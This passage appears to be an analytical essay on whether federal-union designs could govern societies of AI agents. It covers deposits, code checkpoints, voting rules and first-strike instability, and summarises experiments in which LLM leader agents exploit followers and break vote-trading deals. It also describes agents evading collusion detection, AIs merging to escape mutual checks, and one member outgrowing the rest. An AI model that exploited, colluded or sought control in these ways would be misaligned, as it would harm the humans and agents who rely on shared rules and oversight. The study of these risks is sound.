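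The EU can do this because companies want access to its large market, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade to draw countries in. A developer that cares more about military power than European customers has less to fear from losing that access. The Act also exempts AI systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it could not stop an arms race even among the EU's own members.

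## Could AI agents be members of such a union?

The EU's AI Act binds the companies that supply AI, and the proposed treaties would bind governments, but neither gives AI agents any standing of their own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model with software around it that lets it plan a step, act, observe the result and repeat. A union could treat such agents as subjects who must obey its laws, as officials who carry them out, or as members who vote on them. Each role depends on facts about people that may not hold for AI agents.

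### Laws for agents that can be copied

Punishment deters people partly because a person has one body, a lasting name and something to lose. An AI agent may own nothing, and its operator can delete it and start an identical one under a new name. A fine does little to deter an agent that can discard its identity. Cooperation through repeated dealings also fails, because nobody can shun a past cheat they do not recognise.

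One way to make AI agents follow a union's rules is to punish their owners. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy of agents in which a public record links every agent to a responsible human, who pays a deposit and loses money if the agent breaks the rules. If an agent could gain $100 by cheating and monitors catch one cheat in five, the owner must stand to lose more than $500. Deposits could deter ordinary fraud, but no deposit is large enough to deter an agent that could win lasting control over the others. Ruan and Zhang accept that an owner willing to lose the money could go on cheating until someone noticed. The scheme also can't restrain an agent whose owner has lost control of it.

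A union could instead make some violations impossible. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes a constitution for agents that run heating and other building systems for owners with conflicting interests. It would bind every agent, whoever built it, and be harder to amend than ordinary rules. A computer simulation of the building would check each command before it reached the equipment and block forbidden ones, a kind of control that no human federation has had over its citizens.

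But a checkpoint can only stop acts, so it cannot make an agent contribute what it owes. Failure to contribute was the main problem under the Articles of Confederation. A checkpoint also fails if an agent can reach the equipment by another route. Ghoroghi points out that the simulation will sometimes be wrong, so people need ways to audit it and appeal against it. Whoever controls a checkpoint that every act must pass could also quietly add to the list of forbidden acts.

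### Officials who never refuse

Rulers need many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, as two New England governors did in the War of 1812. AI officials that obeyed every order would remove this check. A government that used them as its tax collectors, police and soldiers would need the consent of very few people. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024) warns that computing could destabilise the international order by reducing the number of decision-makers involved in what states do.

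Governments have already begun to use AI in this way. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) lists systems that allocate benefits, process immigration claims and assess criminal risk. It calls these acts of rule, and argues that legislatures should have to authorise them and that local bodies should be able to refuse them. A member of a federation could then refuse to let the centre's AI officials work through its administration, much as American states can decline to carry out federal policy. That right would be worth less if the centre could afford to run a complete administration of its own, which it usually cannot do today because it would have to hire too many people.

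AI officials might also strengthen a constitution. A government can threaten or dismiss a human official who refuses an illegal order, but an AI official trained to refuse might have no career or family to worry about. Developers already train models on written principles. Ghoroghi describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against such principles, but thinks a society of agents also needs outside enforcement. Since anyone able to retrain the officials could make them obey illegal orders, the members would need joint control over changes to the model, perhaps by dividing the keys to it as the founders of an Intelsat for AGI would.

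A further problem is that copies of the same model may all make the same decision. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 officials, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is over 99 per cent if they decide independently, but only 5 per cent if they are copies that all respond alike. Copies that wrongly judged a lawful order to be illegal could also bring the whole government to a halt. Using models from several developers would reduce both risks, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

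AgentCity includes AI officials called clerks, who register agents, run debates, supply evidence and turn decisions into computer code. They have no votes and put up no deposits, so they have less to gain from bending the rules. But Ruan and Zhang assume the clerks are trustworthy and leave the problem of corrupt clerks to later work.

### One agent, one vote?

AI agents can multiply in minutes, whereas human populations grow too slowly for a state to win next year's vote by having more children. Suppose five members of a union each have 1,000 agents, and one of them, member A, increases its total to 10,000.

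| Voting rule | A's share before copying | A's share afterwards | What A can then do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per agent | 20% | 71% | Pass or block anything |
| Equal fixed votes per member | 20% | 20% | Nothing |
| Double majority of agents and members | 20% of both | 71% of agents, 20% of members | Block anything, pass nothing |

Voting by headcount gives the most influence to the members that copy themselves fastest, and the others would have to copy themselves too or lose influence. Giving each member a fixed number of votes removes that incentive. Requiring a double majority, of both members and total population, only partly solves the problem, because a member could still copy itself enough times to block decisions.

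AgentCity gives each agent one vote but requires a deposit for each registration, so a rich owner can buy more votes by registering more agents. Its software also looks for agents that rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways. This might expose five agents that submit identical rankings, but Ruan and Zhang admit that small groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, could escape detection. Honest copies of one model might also agree so often that the software would flag them as conspirators.

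Fixed votes become harder to defend as populations diverge. Each of A's 10,000 agents has a tenth of the influence of an agent elsewhere, which is a problem if the new agents have interests that deserve representation. Switzerland tolerates a larger gap in influence between voters in Appenzell Innerrhoden and Zurich when it counts cantonal votes. But Zurich, unlike A, cannot rapidly create voters to win referendums.

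Fixed votes can also stop matching members' real power. If A comes to do most of the union's work with a fifth of the votes, it may prefer to leave or to take control by force. Holland accepted a vote far smaller than its contribution because it needed the other Dutch provinces as a buffer. A member with nothing to fear outside the union would have less reason to accept this. Adjusting the votes every ten years would reduce the mismatch, but members would then rush to copy themselves before each count. It might be better to base votes on something no member could multiply quickly, such as the number of humans it represents, though this would give agents themselves no weight.

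### When power moves faster than the constitution

A constitution rests on a rough balance of power among the parties, and that balance can shift before they have time to amend the text. Intelsat's members took nine years to replace their first terms. Suppose one member of an AI union starts with 10 per cent of the computing power and doubles it every six months while the others add none. After two years it has 64 per cent of the total. A member that expects this has reason to postpone any bargain until it is stronger, and the others have reason to act before it becomes too strong for them.

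Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of an online book on cooperation and technology, calls the second danger first-strike instability. If a government or an AI expects that a rival will be able to take over the world, it may try to destroy the rival first. The chapter points out that this could happen even if a takeover were impossible, as long as people believed it was possible.

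A union could try to write rules that adjust themselves. For example, a rule might limit each member to a fifth of the computing power and automatically transfer any excess to the others. This would avoid a slow amendment, but the union would still have to detect the excess and take it from a member that was growing stronger. It would also have to count better methods as well as chips, because a member could double its effective power with the same hardware.

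### Many centres or one?

Foresight Institute still thinks that divided power is the best model for a world with advanced AI. It argues that giving a single all-powerful AI the right goals is difficult, since people have never agreed on what those are. It would rather have many AIs and humans check each other, as the institutions of the American Constitution do. An agent that is small compared with the rest has an interest in upholding the common rules, because it depends on others to get what it wants.

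The chapter adds that humans could still benefit from trade with AIs that were better at everything, since each side gains by specialising in what it does relatively well. This is sound economics, but it does not guarantee that human work would pay enough to live on, or explain why a much stronger party would trade for land or energy that it could take. Foresight Institute says that AIs' goals need not worry anyone if all interaction is voluntary. But keeping it voluntary is most of the task, and human federations have needed courts and often soldiers to do that.

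AI might also make a single centre more likely. Checks and balances depend on the parties remaining rivals, but two AIs with different goals might build a successor that served both, and then no longer need to watch each other. Human states cannot merge like this, because their people go on disagreeing afterwards. The merged AI would be stronger than any system left out, so other AIs would have reason to join it quickly. Humans could not join on the same terms. Copies of an AI that already shared a goal would not need to merge. Foresight Institute warns of part of this danger, that AIs might cooperate better than humans, and cites research suggesting that AIs able to inspect one another's code could cooperate where people would not.

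The strength of this case depends on whether AIs can verify one another's goals. Before agreeing to a merger, an AI would have to know what its partner really wanted and whether the successor would honour the deal. Nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights, though more capable systems may learn to. If they do, a balance of power among AIs could disappear much faster than one among states. A union that protected humans would then need checks that humans controlled.

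### Thirty agents and their leaders

Researchers have begun to test small versions of these questions. In October 2026, *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) examined whether AI agents would form several centres and whether the threat of leaving would restrain their leaders. In its game, an agent that works alone loses 1 per round to upkeep. A group splits that loss equally, but each follower also loses 0.6 by giving up control. The leader can exploit a follower by taking another 0.4 per round, and followers can change groups only every five rounds.

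A follower in a group of two would lose 0.5 plus 0.6, or 1.1, so nobody should join one. The loss falls to 0.93 in a group of three and is smaller still in larger groups. But the more followers a leader has, the less it loses when one leaves. In a group of seven, permanently losing a follower raises the leader's share of the costs from a seventh to a sixth. That adds up to about 2.3 over the expected rest of the game, more than the roughly 2.0 the leader gains by exploiting the follower for five rounds. In a group of eight, the leader would lose only about 1.7, so it does better by exploiting the follower. The threat of leaving can therefore protect followers only in groups of three to seven, so thirty agents would need at least five leaders.

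Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran the game ten times with thirty copies of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. Five runs started with one leader over all the agents, and five started with every agent independent. Each run had twenty periods of five rounds.

| | Started under one leader | Started independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
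| Share of followers' rounds in which the leader exploited them, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the total gain from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres emerged in every run, even those that started under a single leader, but they were not stable. Groups grew to as many as 14 agents, lost members whom the leader had exploited, and formed again. In the runs that started under a single leader, followers ended up worse off on average than if they had worked alone, which is why the leaders' share exceeds 100 per cent.

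The threat of leaving was weak because leaders could often replace the agents they lost, contrary to the assumption in the calculation above. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also showed the same situations to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol. It was about as willing to lead as Luna but began new exploitation in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, the main point in its explanations was usually that new followers would arrive, while the main point in Luna's was the harm from losing existing ones. Sol only answered questions about Luna's games, so nobody knows how a society of Sol agents would develop.

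The rules helped followers in one way, since they always detected exploitation and had to leave when they did. But agents could not see what a leader did to others, and they had no constitution specifying when to leave together. De Figueiredo and Weingast's model gives members such a constitution, so the experiment mostly shows how poorly exit works when each victim leaves alone. It also bears on the argument about copies, because all thirty agents used the same model and leaders still exploited their followers about half of the time. Sharing a model does not give agents a shared goal when each has its own payoff.

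AgentCity would test a fuller constitution. Agents would pass laws written as computer code, software would carry them out, and humans would judge disputes. Ruan and Zhang plan to compare four levels of governance, with 200 agents over 200 rounds, and to add 15 hostile agents halfway through. They predict that the full system will complete more than 80 per cent of its project stages and an ungoverned economy less than 40 per cent. They had run only a pilot with five agents when they published the design in April 2026.

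Even if the forecasts prove right, AgentCity's agents would not be full members of a federation. They vote on tasks, budgets and deadlines, but only humans can change the constitution or the procedure for making laws. Their position is closer to that of an American city, whose powers the state can take back.

### Will agents pay to enforce rules?

A union without a strong centre needs members willing to punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose in each of 15 rounds between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Each agent had 20 tokens to keep or put into its group's common pool. Agents using Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions 99.6 per cent of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average. Those using o1-mini, an early reasoning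 model, chose it 28 per cent of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. In the human experiment that inspired the study, 93 per cent of people chose the group with sanctions by the end.

The people punished more often than they rewarded, while the Llama agents hardly punished at all, so enforcement may have contributed little to the agents' cooperation. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the gap between reasoning and other models may no longer exist.

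Later experiments cast more doubt on punishment among agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raises people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowers those of language-model agents, whatever the model's size. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of nine models, with the largest falls in the models that spent the most on punishment.

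Training can change how much AI agents contribute to a group. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards for the whole group. As training went on, its agents' contributions fell from 81 to 31 per cent of what they had when there was no punishment, but stayed between 94 and 97 per cent when there was. The same agents gave much less to a wider union. When they could give to their own team or to a pool that helped all eight agents, the pool never got more than 1 per cent.

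Agents also seem to expect someone else to enforce the rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote their own rules in 30 runs. They proposed many penalties, but always for an overseer or the system itself to impose, and never asked an agent to pay to punish another. Agents that designed a union this way would give it a central power from the start and would then have to restrain that power.

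Elections may not be enough to hold leaders accountable in a union of AI agents. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents had a manager who could punish and reward the others, and they held a vote every five rounds. Groups whose agents all used the same model kept their first manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed theirs in only 4 of 48. The challengers usually split the opposition vote. When the manager received a salary, several models began trading favours for votes for the first time, though agents honoured only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace.

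Seyedin and colleagues credit managers with making the xAI model Grok 3 cooperate. Its agents contributed something in 16 per cent of turns without a manager and in every turn with one. But the managed groups could also talk, and in a separate test talking alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent, so the manager may explain little of the increase. Each setup had only five runs, and agents could not leave.

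Small changes in wording can also change such results. Bin Tareaf ran twelve openly available models more than 9,000 times and found that listing two choices in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Models may also repeat what they have read about famous experiments. In one bargaining game, Bin Tareaf guaranteed agents 40 points if they rejected an offer, yet one model accepted every offer, including those of 10. Eight of eleven models matched people's contributions in the first round of a public-goods game, but none did by the tenth, which is a serious weakness for studying how long a union lasts.

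Simulations are still useful for finding flaws with little effort. If simulated leaders exploit followers even when they are sure to be caught, a designer should not rely on followers' freedom to leave as the only safeguard. A good result would prove much less, because one hundred rounds is a short history for a union. The old Swiss Confederacy would have looked like a success at any time before it collapsed in 1798. The simulated agents also could not copy themselves, build weapons, rewrite the rules or gain anything outside the game.

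### Shared rules between organisations

The nearest thing to such a union in practice is a platform on which several organisations run their agents under common rules. Reid and colleagues, in a report for the Australian government, call this federated governance and distinguish it from a system in which one organisation controls every agent, and from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. A company that sends its agent to a shared marketplace can still correct or switch off that agent, but not the agents of its suppliers and competitors. No single company can fix the failures that come from the way agents interact.

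In a federated arrangement the organisations are the members, and the agents are subjects and sometimes officials. If the rules count votes by company, a company gains no extra say by running more copies of an agent. There is also someone to punish who has a bank account and a legal address. But the platform depends on each organisation to control its own agents, much as Congress depended on the states to collect its money. Reid and colleagues leave out cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules, so their framework does not cover deliberate shirking by members. They also find gaps in coordination that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.
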